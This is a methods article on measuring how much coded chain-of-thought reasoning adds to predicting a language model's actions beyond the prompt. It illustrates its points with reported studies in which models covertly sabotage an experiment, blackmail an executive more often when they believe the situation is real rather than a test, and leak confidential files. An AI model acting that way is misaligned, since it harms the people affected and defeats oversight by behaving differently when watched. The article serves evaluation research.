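# How much coded reasoning adds to predicting a language model's action beyond the prompt

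## The question and the data it needs

A large language model generates text by randomly drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Many current models write out reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Safety researchers read this text for signs of what the model will do. Some also code it by applying a written rule to each piece of reasoning and recording whether it expresses a certain value or a certain understanding of the situation. The incremental predictive value of these codes is how much they improve a prediction of the model's final action over one made from the prompt alone.

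That last condition matters because the prompt influences both the reasoning and the action. Suppose a user asks an agent (a model with tools such as email) for a confidential file. If the user mentions a deadline, the model may write more about urgency and also send the file more often. Mentions of urgency will then be correlated with sending the file in records pooled from many prompts. But among runs on any single prompt, those that mention urgency may send the file no more often than the rest, in which case the prompt alone would have predicted the action just as well.

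A similar problem appears in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), although there the runs differ by model rather than by prompt. The study ran each of twelve models 20 times in a simulated AI laboratory whose experiment the agent had reason to object to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs, while the other models did so in 1 of their 220 runs combined. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the model that most often wrote that the scenario might be a test, in 12 of its 20 runs. The remark and the sabotage therefore go together across models, but hardly at all within Gemini's own runs, where it covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs with the remark and 4 of the 8 without it. Lynch and colleagues consider this split weak evidence either way.

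Coded reasoning can help predict a model's action even when the prompt stays the same. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports 500 runs of Claude Opus 4 on a single prompt, which described a chance to blackmail an executive and told the model to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Claude blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real (about 59 of 107) and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in an evaluation (about 21 of 324). Every run had the same prompt, so differences between prompts cannot explain the gap.

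How much the prompt leaves open probably varies a lot by task. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied whether four open-weight models refuse or comply with harmful and harmless requests in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* A simple classifier given a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning predicted whether the model would later refuse or comply with an AUC (defined below) of 0.84 to 0.95. They generated one response per prompt for this test, so the AUC mainly reflects differences between prompts. This is good evidence that the prompt determines much of the outcome, but it gives little information about why two runs on the same prompt might differ.

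Codes can improve a prediction even if the reasoning has no effect on the action, so a better prediction doesn't show that the reasoning causes the action. Studying causes requires an intervention. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a hint into the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes.

### Terms, with small numbers

The *prompt* is everything the model receives before it starts to write, including instructions and documents. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a military contractor's confidential blueprints and a request for them from a supposed rival company. The experiment used eight prompts, each with a system prompt that set a different goal. A *rollout* is one complete response to one prompt, including the reasoning and the final action. The experiment had 100 rollouts for each goal, or 800 in total. The *final action*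 is the outcome to predict, recorded as 1 if the model leaks the documents and 0 if it does not. The model leaked them in 84 of the 100 rollouts under the goal of individual autonomy, and in 2 of the 100 under the goal of putting ethical principles first. A *code* is a label for the reasoning, which can also be 1 or 0. For example, the code "Mentions that this may be an evaluation" would be 1 for 12 of Gemini's 20 rollouts in the laboratory scenario and 0 for the other 8.

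*Log loss* scores a predictor's probabilities. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to what happened in each rollout, averaged over all rollouts. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 that the agent will send a file scores 0.22 nats if the agent sends it and 1.61 if it does not, whereas a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.69 either way.

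*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen rollout that includes the action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting half. For example, two rollouts with the action might score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it 0.6 and 0.2. The rollout with the action scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Halving every score would change the log loss but not the AUC.

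Both measures come out too favourable on the data used to fit the model. Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, warns that adding variables always produces an apparent improvement on that data. *Cross-validation* deals with this by predicting only data left out of the fitting. With 50 prompts and 100 rollouts of each, an analyst could divide the 5,000 rollouts into five parts of 1,000, fit the model on four parts, predict the fifth, and repeat until every part has been predicted. Grouped cross-validation also keeps all 100 rollouts of a prompt in the same part, so each part holds ten whole prompts.

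### The three models

The comparison requires three models. Logistic regression, the usual choice for a binary outcome, models the log-odds of the action as a weighted sum of the predictors. Here *x* is the information about the prompt, *k* is the codes, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that the analyst estimates separately for each model.

| Model | Log-odds of the action | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
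| Base rate only | *a* | The overall share of rollouts with the action |
| Prompt information | *a* + *bx* | The above, plus what the prompt contains |
| Prompt information plus codes | *a* + *bx* + *ck* | The above, plus the coded reasoning |

These are *nested models*, meaning each contains every predictor of the one above it. For example, the second model might have three prompt features, and the third would have those three plus two codes. The change in predictive performance from the first model to the second measures the contribution of the prompt, and the change from the second to the third is the incremental predictive value of the codes.

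Comparing a predictor fitted on the codes alone with the base rate shows how well the codes predict the action, but not how much they add beyond the prompt. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), for instance, tests whether raters can predict a language model's final recommendation from its reasoning alone. Raters could succeed using only facts that the reasoning repeats from the prompt.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give the comparison a formal version. They write X for the prompt, Z for the reasoning, O for the output and Y for the attribute of the output that a monitor should detect, such as whether a piece of code cheats its tests. X influences Z, and X and Z together influence O. The "uplift" from the reasoning is then the accuracy of the best possible predictor with access to X and Z, minus the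 accuracy of the best possible predictor with access to X alone. They prove that

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X), the conditional mutual information, is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y that comes from learning Z when X is already known. If this quantity is 0.02 nats, the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. If it is zero, the reasoning cannot raise accuracy at all, however closely it tracks the outcome across different prompts.

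The result applies to ideal predictors that have the full text. Codes condense the text, so they contain at most the information in it, and a model fitted on limited data may use even that information poorly. Accuracy can also miss improvements in a forecast. If a code correctly moves a forecast from 0.1 to 0.3, the predicted label is still "no" and accuracy stays the same, but log loss changes.

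### Where the comparison comes from

Psychologists have asked this question about their tests for about seventy years, calling it incremental validity. Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, trace the idea to work on personnel selection in the 1950s, when Cronbach and Gleser, among others, suggested that a new test should add to what the best available methods could predict. Sechrest set out the concept in 1963, requiring a test to improve on a brief case history, simple biographical data and a short interview, as well as on chance. In 1973, Wiggins added a comparison with the base rate and cautioned that an increment found at one base rate may not hold where the base rate is very different.

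The standard analysis enters the baseline first and the new test second, so any predictive power they share is credited to the baseline. In Hunsley and Meyer's example, test A alone accounts for 15% of the variance in an outcome, test B alone for 20%, and both together for 24%. With test A as the baseline, test B adds 9 percentage points, less than half of the 20% it accounts for alone.

This standard is strict only if the baseline is good. When test A measures its trait badly, test B can seem to add something merely because it picks up the part of that trait that A missed. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) found in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* that the usual regression methods can produce false claims of this kind at very high rates, in some cases close to 100%, and that large samples make the problem worse. If the prompt is described crudely,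 coded reasoning could likewise seem to improve the prediction merely because it picks up what the description missed.

Medical researchers face the same question whenever someone proposes a new blood test or other marker of disease. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, write r(X) for a risk model with the established markers and r(X, X*) for the same model with the new marker added. They are interested in comparing those two models, not r(X) with r(X*), the model with the new marker alone. Cook notes that in cardiology many promising markers are strongly associated with disease but don't change the AUC by a meaningful amount. *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention* (2026), a review of heart patients, explains that age, diabetes, kidney function and similar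 variables may already carry the marker's information. In simulations by Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*, the gain from a new marker was inversely proportional to the accuracy of the model without it. So codes that look valuable beside a weak prompt-only baseline could look nearly useless beside a strong one.

Cancer research may offer the closest medical parallel to separating a code's predictive value from the prompt's. *Beyond Molecular Classification* (2026), a review of markers in endometrial cancer, distinguishes four claims about a marker: that it is associated with the outcome, that it remains associated after adjustment for the tumour's molecular class, that it separates outcomes within a single class, and that it improves a prediction model. The same four claims can be made about a code, with the prompt in place of the molecular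 class. Oncologists have trouble testing the third claim because restricting the analysis to one class leaves few patients. Researchers who study language models have an advantage here because they can run the same prompt as often as their budget allows and observe its action rate directly.

### A running example and its data layout

An invented data set illustrates the method. An agent holds a confidential file that a rule forbids it to share, and a user asks for the file. The prompts come in three equally common kinds, which differ in the deadline the user mentions. Within each kind, all prompts have the same action rate.

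| Kind of prompt | Rollouts in which the agent sends the file | Rollouts with the code "sees the request as urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 10% | 10% |
| Deadline this week | 50% | 50% |
| Deadline within the hour | 90% | 90% |

"Sees the request as urgent" is a code for understanding. On a given prompt, it appears at the rate in the table regardless of what the agent goes on to do. In 100 rollouts without a deadline, the code appears in 1 of the 10 where the agent sends the file and in 9 of the 90 where it does not.

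The second code, "ranks the task above the rule", concerns values. On every prompt, it appears in 80% of the rollouts that send the file and 20% of those that do not. When the prompt sets no deadline, it appears in 8 of the 10 rollouts that send the file and 18 of the 90 that do not. For a given prompt and action, the two codes occur independently.

The urgency and values codes would look much alike if we only counted them by kind of prompt. The urgency code rises from 10% to 50% to 90% of rollouts as the deadline gets closer, and the values code rises from 26% to 50% to 74%. The difference between them appears only when we compare rollouts on the same prompt, so the data must have one row per rollout and several rows for each prompt.

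| Prompt identifier | Prompt feature: deadline | Code: urgent | Code: task above rule | Action: file sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 02 | Within the hour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 02 | Within the hour | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 02 | Within the hour | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The identifier shows which rows come from the same prompt, and the analyst needs it later to keep them on the same side of each split. These rows share the same prompt features, but their codes and actions can differ. The action column should come from the final output alone. Ri and colleagues did this by running four automatic classifiers on each final response and counting it as a refusal if at least three of them agreed.

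Testing whether a code and the action vary together while the prompt stays fixed requires more than one row per prompt. How many rows are enough depends on the purpose. Lynch and colleagues consider twenty runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but too few to rank models by how often it occurs. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* uses 100 generations for each of 50 queries, per model and condition, all at the same sampling temperature (the setting that controls how much the output varies). A prompt has a single action rate only for a fixed model under fixed sampling settings, so both need to stay constant across a prompt's rows.

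## Coding the reasoning without coding the action

A coder fills in the two code columns of that table by reading each rollout's reasoning. The codes should describe only the model's values and its understanding of the situation. If they also describe what the model did, they will predict the action trivially, because they already include it.

### Writing the codebook

A codebook is the set of rules that coders follow. For each code, it should state what the text must contain to get a 1 and what looks similar but gets a 0, with an example of each. Value codes cover what the model treats as important, such as honesty or a company rule. Codes for understanding cover what the model believes about the situation, such as how soon the user needs the file or whether the rule applies to it. Coders need both kinds to distinguish a model that has overlooked the rule from one that gives it little weight,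 since either may send the file.

Small changes in wording can bring the action into a code, as in these two versions of each code from the running example.

| Code | Wording that includes the action | Wording that leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the request as urgent | "Thinks the request is urgent enough to send the file" | "States that the user needs the file soon" |
| Ranks the task above the rule | "Decides to finish the task despite the rule" | "States that finishing the task matters more than the rule" |

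You can test a coding rule by writing a short piece of reasoning for every combination of code and action. For example, "This deadline matters more than the sharing rule, but I can't tell who is asking, so I'll check first" gets a 1 for the second code even though the agent doesn't send the file. If nobody can write a believable example of the code without the action, the code probably just records the action.

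Coders should develop these rules on prompts left out of the test. Otherwise they may adjust the rules, perhaps without noticing, to fit what happened in the test rollouts. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) give a useful model of the procedure in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, a study of how language models reason while writing and fixing Python code. Annotators first read 48 pieces of reasoning in four rounds. When the last round produced no new category, they froze a list of six, such as "Verification" for text that checks a proposed answer. Three annotators then tried the list on eight new pieces and clarified the rules for borderline cases. After that, two of them coded the main sample of 104 pieces without changing the codebook further. The annotators never saw whether the model's solution was correct.

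The three samples in that study share no reasoning text. A prediction test also needs samples that share no prompts, because rollouts on the same prompt resemble one another. In the running example, the analyst would set aside a few prompts of each kind, write the codebook from their rollouts, and never use those prompts again.

The prompts set aside should still be the same type as the test prompts. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) began with 17 codes for the reasons models give when they must choose which of two groups of people to save. They had to add six more for a set of everyday moral dilemmas. Four of the new codes (preventing harm, honesty, duty and overall consequences) covered 88% of the main reasons DeepSeek V3.2 gave in those dilemmas when the prompt contained no attempt to influence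 it, and the original list would have missed almost all of those reasons.

Freezing the codebook means fixing the rules and the list of codes that will enter the prediction model. If a language model does the coding, the analyst should also fix its version, instructions and sampling settings. Coders then receive the reasoning in random order, without the final action.

### How the action gets into the codes

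Hiding the final action isn't enough if the model states it in the reasoning. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before answering with a 12-line function. The reasoning already contained the complete function, followed by another 211 tokens. An agent may similarly write "I'll send the file now" just before sending it. One of the study's six categories, "Closure", applies to text in which the model declares its answer ready. The label is sensible for describing how models reason, but a predictor that used it would mostly be detecting the announcement.

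A code can also restate the decision. Blandfort and colleagues use a language model to label each reason as absent from the text, mentioned without a clear commitment to it, or "mentioned and acted on". The last label applies when the model that wrote the text claims to base its decision on that reason, whether or not its actual choice fits. Suppose that model must choose between saving five rich people and saving four poor people. If the reason "save more lives" is labeled "mentioned and acted on", the model has in effect said that it will save the five.

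The same paper classifies how the reasoning deals with a cue in the prompt, such as a sentence saying that most people prefer one of the groups. One class, "going along", covers reasoning in which the model writes that it will follow the cue. Comparisons in this class showed larger shifts toward the group favoured by the cue. This is partly a result of how the class is defined, because it records a stated intention to choose that group.

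Merging the two "mentioned" statuses would remove most of the stated decision from the code, but it would also make the code less specific. In the everyday dilemmas, DeepSeek V3.2 mentioned duty in about half of its reasoning, but duty was its main reason in only about 14% of the cases without a cue.

Coders may know or guess the action. The instructions that Blandfort and colleagues give their coding model include the line "The model chose: B". This suits their aim of describing how models justify a choice, but anyone testing prediction would have to delete it. Even without that line, a coder who notices a cautious tone may expect a refusal and mark "respects the rule" when no sentence supports it. Blandfort and colleagues also ask for a quotation to support each code, which should limit such guesses.

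### What a stated choice gives away

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, measured how closely a model's action follows its stated choice. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a set of 252 conflicts in which it could protect an assigned goal only by doing harm. In one, it could keep a hospital open only by sending confidential documents to an outsider. The model had to choose either the harmful option or refusal by answering with a single letter, and then make a tool call that carried out one of the two.

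Jaipersaud and Creager inserted the answer letter themselves to learn what follows each answer, including answers that the model would rarely give. They tested both letters on the same prompts, using ten versions of every conflict, which gave 2,520 responses per letter. The model took the harmful action in 71 responses (2.8%) after an inserted refusal and in 2,483 (98.5%) after an inserted harmful choice.

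They also measured the effect on prediction. On conflicts left out of the fitting, a predictor that used the inserted letter and a few details of the prompt's format had a log loss 0.592 nats lower than one that always predicted the same rate. Since about half of all responses were harmful, the constant prediction would score about 0.69, so the letter removed most of the loss. Letting the prediction also vary with the type of goal, the type of harm and the language model's initial preference lowered the loss by only another 0.013 nats.

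A code for a stated choice could dominate the analysis in the same way. In the running example, a predictor that uses the deadline can reach a log loss of 0.448 nats. Adding the code "ranks the task above the rule" lowers this to 0.335, a gain of 0.113. Suppose a third code, "says it will send the file", matches the action in 98% of the rollouts where the agent sends the file and 98% of those where it doesn't. Adding that code to the deadline lowers the log loss to 0.076, a gain of 0.372. An analyst who entered all the codes together would report a very large gain from coded reasoning, most of it due to the stated choice. Any other code could lower the log loss by at most another 0.076 nats, so the values code might look useless.

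The link between choice and action may well be looser outside the setup Jaipersaud and Creager used. They inserted one letter rather than a passage of reasoning, tested one model, and had it act immediately with a choice of two tools. Blandfort and colleagues found 38 cases in which a model gave saving more lives as its main reason and then chose the smaller group. DeepSeek V3.2 produced 36 of them, apparently because it mixed up the two options.

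Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, found a wider gap between judgement and behaviour. Ten models judged whether an agent should carry out a proposed action or check with the user first, then performed the same tasks with tools. Every model checked with the user less often than it had judged an agent should, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. But the judgements and actions came from separate runs, so this is weaker evidence about a choice a model states just before acting.

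Even if "says it will send the file" matched the action in only 90% of rollouts, it would still add 0.220 nats, about twice as much as the values code. Any set of codes meant to measure values and understanding should therefore exclude stated choices. Stated choices can still be useful to a monitor that reads the reasoning in time to stop an action, and an analyst with that purpose can report their contribution separately.

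### Removing the leak, and what it costs

One remedy is to cut the reasoning off just before the model states its decision. A first coder marks the earliest sentence that states a decision, and a second coder applies the codebook only to the text before it. *Think Before You Lie* also truncates its reasoning texts. Cutting the text there discards anything the model writes after stating its decision, including second thoughts, and leaves nothing to code if the model decides in its first line.

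The position of the cut can also reveal the action. If the agent tends to refuse quickly and deliberate longer before sending the file, the shortened texts will be shorter for refusals and contain fewer codes. Cutting every text after the same number of tokens avoids this, but cutting at the same percentage doesn't, because the percentage depends on the total length, which is unknown until the model has finished. With any fixed cut, the remaining text may still include the decision.

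Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this would happen often, at least in programming. One of their rules cut off the reasoning shortly after the first code that could serve as a final solution. On the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval Pro, it removed an average of 39% to 41% of the reasoning, depending on the model, so solutions tended to appear well before the end.

They also switched off Qwen3-32B's reasoning, gave it shortened reasoning text and asked it for a solution. Given its own earlier reasoning on HumanEval Pro, the model solved 76.8% of the tasks with the full text, 74.2% with the first half and 72.0% with the first quarter. The difference between the full text and the first half was not statistically significant. In separate runs without reasoning, it solved 71.1%, so the prompt alone was enough for most tasks.

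It takes less work to keep the whole text and remove the codes that resemble the outcome, but coders still read the announcement of the action, which may influence how they apply the remaining codes. Removing codes can also discard real information, since a model that ranks the task above the rule is already close to deciding. People will disagree about which codes are too close to the outcome, so the analyst should settle this when freezing the codebook. A choice made after seeing which codes predict the action in the test data could bias the result in either direction.

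The most informative approach is to code the reasoning at several cut points, such as the first 100 tokens, the first 300 and the full text, and report how much each improves prediction over the prompt alone. If prediction already improves before most rollouts contain a decision, stated decisions are unlikely to explain the improvement. An improvement that appears only with the full text is harder to interpret, because the later text may contain reasoning about values or only a statement of the choice. Using several cut points takes more coding work, gives coders less evidence in the short texts, and produces several results to test instead of one.

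Sometimes the provider releases only a summary of the reasoning, so none of this is fully possible. Blandfort and colleagues, for example, refer to reasoning summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A summary may leave out doubts or emphasise the eventual decision. Cutting a summary short is also unreliable if it was written after the reasoning ended, because even its first sentence may reflect the model's last thought. Results from summaries therefore apply only to summaries, and the full reasoning might predict the action better or worse.

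### Coder agreement

Coders will sometimes disagree about the same text. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement of two coders after correcting for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply similar corrections and can handle more than two coders. In Huang and colleagues' main sample, two annotators gave the same label to 2,703 of 3,943 segments, or 68.6%. The reported kappa of 0.57 implies that chance alone would have produced about 27% agreement. In the earlier trial, three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 on 92 segments. The two statistics are not strictly comparable, but the drop suggests that a small trial can make a codebook look more reliable than it is.

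An overall agreement figure can hide problems with rare codes. Pochampally had three people label 156 scenarios according to what an agent should do: act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.543 for acting versus everything else and 0.437 for all four labels. A majority chose "refuse" for only one scenario, so these figures provide almost no evidence of how consistently people apply that label. Analysts should report agreement for each code separately and double-code extra examples of the rare ones.

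Annotators can disagree because of the codebook or because of the text. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) asked models whether one statement follows from another and, in a preliminary analysis, had annotators classify the reasoning. For models trained to reason at length, the annotators mostly agreed on which signals were present but disagreed on which single category best described the text. Coding each signal separately as 1 or 0 should help here. For the other models, the annotators still disagreed after breaking the categories down, probably because the reasoning itself was vague, and a better codebook can't do much about vague reasoning.

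Agreement with people is also weak evidence that an automatic coder responds to the right features. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after looking at the scenarios, and it matched the human majority more often than eight of the ten language models did. But when he changed one important feature of a scenario, such as whether a deletion could be undone, the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs. A coding model could be tested in a similar way, by editing one sentence of the reasoning so that a code should change and checking whether it does. The wording of the instructions matters too. The share of cases in which one model chose to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points across five equivalent wordings of the same question.

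### How coding errors change the measured gain

Random errors make a code less informative, and in the running example they quickly shrink the gain from the values code. Errors that depend on the action can make a code appear to improve prediction when it doesn't. The figures below assume the best possible prediction model and a baseline that includes the deadline.

| Code and coding errors | Gain in log loss (nats) |
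|---|---|
| Values code, no errors | 0.113 |
| Values code, 10% of labels flipped at random | 0.070 |
| Values code, 20% of labels flipped at random | 0.038 |
| Urgency code, no errors | 0 |
| Urgency code, 30% of labels copied from the action | 0.036 |

The last row describes a coder who knows what the agent did and finds 30% of the texts unclear. The coder marks these unclear texts as urgent whenever the agent sent the file. The urgency code then appears to add about a third as much as a perfectly coded values code, although it adds nothing. This error is hard to detect afterwards because the share of rollouts coded as urgent stays the same for each kind of prompt. If a second coder also knows the action and does the same, the two will agree on every unclear text, and kappa will rise.

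Dropping unclear texts can bias the results even when coders do not know the action. When Pochampally let models answer in their own words, 130 of 1,440 answers did not fit any of the four labels. If the agent acts differently in rollouts with vague reasoning, dropping those rollouts changes the action rates that the analyst is trying to predict. Coding their reasoning as "unclear" keeps them in the data.

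Coding errors that depend on the prompt inflate the gain when the baseline describes the prompt poorly. Suppose the baseline ignores the deadline and predicts 50% for every rollout. The urgency code, correctly applied, then appears to add 0.094 nats because it carries information about the deadline. A coder who has read the prompts might mark every rollout with a deadline within the hour as urgent and all those without a deadline as not urgent. If the other prompts are coded as before, the apparent gain rises to 0.150. Both gains fall to zero once the baseline includes the deadline.

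## Building a prompt-only baseline strong enough to be fair

The urgency code can look quite useful against a weak baseline. The agent in the running example sends the file in half of all rollouts, so a baseline that uses only this overall rate has a log loss of 0.693 nats. The agent sends the file in 71.3% of the rollouts with the urgency code and 28.7% of those without it. A predictor that uses the code therefore lowers the log loss to 0.599 and reaches an AUC of 0.713, but all of this gain comes from the deadline in the prompt.

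A baseline can also capture only part of the relevant information in the prompt, such as whether the user mentions a deadline but not how soon it is. The table gives the results for the best possible predictor in each case.

| Baseline | Log loss of the baseline | Gain from the urgency code | Gain from the values code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate only | 0.693 | 0.094 | 0.193 |
| Whether there is a deadline | 0.516 | 0.012 | 0.133 |
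| Which deadline | 0.448 | 0 | 0.113 |

With the middle baseline, the urgency code still appears to add a little because it helps separate the two kinds of deadline. The values code adds real information on every prompt, but the weakest baseline overstates its gain by about 70%.

In real data, nobody knows in advance which features of the prompt matter, so the analyst has to try several kinds of baseline, from a single overall rate to the studied model's answer without reasoning.

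### The overall rate and the scenario factors

The overall action rate baseline has one fitted parameter, the share of training rollouts that end in the action. It gives every rollout the same score, so its AUC is always 0.5.

A baseline that leaves out even how often the model gives each answer can mislead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other language models predict its answer to a similar question, such as whether a patient has heart disease. In one version, the predictors without the explanation saw only the new question. Among the Qwen 3 models, the smallest then showed the largest gain when predictors were given its earlier answer and explanation. This model almost always gave the same answer throughout a data set, so its overall answer rate would probably have accounted for most of that gain. In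 the main version, the predictors always saw the earlier answer, and this model's explanations added only 3.8 percentage points, the least of all 18 models.

The next step is to add the factors the researchers varied on purpose. *Propensity Inference* (2026) estimates the effects of 12 such factors on 23 models. The factors include threats, conflicting goals and oversight of the agent's actions, but also the date and the amount of filler text. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) varies the stakes by changing a scenario's background description.

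Logistic regression can give each level of a factor its own weight. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), for example, combines five paraphrases of a scenario with five levels of escalation, such as requests for increasingly sensitive information from a bank customer. It samples each of the 25 combinations 100 times. A regression in which escalation has the same effect under every paraphrase needs nine weights, including the intercept, while one that gives each combination its own rate needs 25. The paraphrases shouldn't matter morally, but they belong in the baseline because they might change what the language model does.

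The prompt-only baseline should include the order of the options, because each order counts as a separate prompt. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), for example, swapped options A and B in half of its runs of comparative questions.

Factors describe only what the designer thought to vary. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) uses 1,080 agent scenarios with conflicting instructions, each written individually rather than from a template. They fall into five types of task, such as choosing which tool to call first. A baseline that used only the type of task would make the same prediction for all 240 tool-choice scenarios, so codes could gain credit for picking up any differences among those scenarios.

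The weights may also differ between models. When *Propensity Inference* assigned its models one of eight goals, the effects were more consistent within model families than between them. An analyst studying several models should therefore fit a separate baseline for each, or at least let the weights vary between models.

### The words of the prompt

A baseline can also use the text of the prompt directly. The simplest method counts words and short phrases, often giving less weight to those that appear in most prompts, and uses the counts in a logistic regression. Another method uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent the meaning of a text.

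Word counts can predict a prompt's label well. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined 400 prompts that researchers use to study whether models can tell a test from ordinary use. Each prompt is labeled "testing" or "deployment", which describes the prompt and not what a model did. A classifier with 725 word features predicted the label with an AUC of 0.993 on prompts not used to fit it. Prompt length alone gave 0.595, and randomly shuffled labels gave 0.515 on average.

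The classifier did so well because the two groups came from different sources. The "testing" prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions, with words such as "choice" and "would", while the "deployment" prompts were real user requests, with words such as "write" and "message". Noël obtained the same AUC of 0.993 on a second collection, which contained harmful and harmless instructions.

Noël kept prompts with the same body text in the same part of the data. This hardly mattered because only five of the 400 prompts repeated an earlier text; the AUC without it was 0.994. It would matter far more with 100 rollouts of every prompt.

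This result is a reason to be careful about baselines, but it is little evidence of how well words predict actions. If a model behaves differently on multiple-choice questions and real requests, a code such as "mentions that this may be a test" could predict its action just by separating the two groups, which word counts would also separate almost perfectly. However, each prompt in Noël's data has one fixed label, while rollouts on the same prompt can end in different actions, and no prompt-only baseline can predict those differences.

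In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023), researchers trained classifiers on 10,000 Quora questions to predict whether ChatGPT would refuse to answer. Logistic regression on weighted counts of phrases up to three words long was right 73.9% of the time, and BERT, a small language model trained for the task, was right 75.9%. The systems are old, but the small difference suggests that word counts are worth trying first.

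Word counts ignore word order. "Finish the report, but do not send the file" and "Send the file, but do not finish the report" have identical counts. Embeddings may distinguish them, although a single embedding of a long agent prompt can lose a short detail such as a deadline.

Both methods can also overfit. An experiment with 50 prompts and 100 rollouts of each has 5,000 rows but only 50 different texts. With 725 word features, a logistic regression could fit the action rates of those 50 prompts almost exactly and still predict badly on new ones. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights. The analyst tries several penalty strengths on parts of the training data, keeping each prompt's rollouts together, and chooses the one with the lowest log loss on the prompts left out. Without this step, a baseline with many features can predict worse than the overall action rate does, and the codes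 may then seem to add more than they do.

### Forecasts from a language model

A language model can read the full prompt and estimate how often the studied model will take the action. Its estimate can reflect features that nobody listed, including negation and combinations of instructions. The forecast itself needs no training data, but its quality depends heavily on what the forecaster knows and which model it is predicting.

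Blandfort and Pawar compared forecasts with measured behaviour for 12 models on nine evaluations, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. They scored each method by the correlation between predicted and measured action rates across an evaluation's conditions. In one evaluation, the conditions were exam subjects, and the rate was how often the model dropped a correct answer when the user disagreed. Most methods had modest average correlations.

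| Prediction method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model forecasts its own behaviour from a description | 0.04 |
| The model forecasts its own behaviour from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model forecasts "capable AI agents in general" from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' measured action rates | 0.53 |

The models therefore showed no advantage in predicting their own actions. If other models have already run on the same prompts, their action rates may make a better baseline, and they use nothing from the rollout the analyst wants to predict. But how well these rates predicted actions varied greatly, with a correlation of 0.89 for choosing wrong answers that earned more points and −0.09 for breaking an airline's rules while serving a customer. These correlations also mostly reflect differences between groups of prompts, so they may not show how well a method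 predicts differences between individual prompts.

A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached an average of 0.28 to 0.30 when given the studied model's measured rates on other conditions. A forecaster would probably do better with both the exact prompt and the action rates of some training prompts than with either alone.

Raw forecasts also need correcting before they are scored with log loss. On six evaluations of harmful behaviour, models given the exact questions forecast rates for themselves that averaged 9 percentage points lower than their forecasts for AI agents in general. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B worked from a description and predicted a rate of 0% for every condition. A forecast of 0% gives an infinite log loss if the action happens even once. Less extreme errors also raise the loss. If the agent sends the file 10% of the time, a forecast of 1% has an average log loss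 of 0.470 nats, compared with 0.325 for a correct forecast.

The correction is another logistic regression, fitted on the training prompts:

log-odds of the action = *a* + *b* · ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)),

where *f* is the forecast, kept slightly away from 0 and 1. The weight *a* corrects forecasts that are generally too high or too low, and *b* corrects those that are too extreme or too cautious. If the forecaster gives the same answer for every prompt, the corrected baseline returns to the overall rate.

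Mayne and colleagues show how much the choice of forecaster can matter. Their five predictors had the studied model's answer to a similar question, so this is not a pure prompt-only baseline, but the choice of forecaster can matter for those baselines too.

| Predictor | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 |
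| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 |

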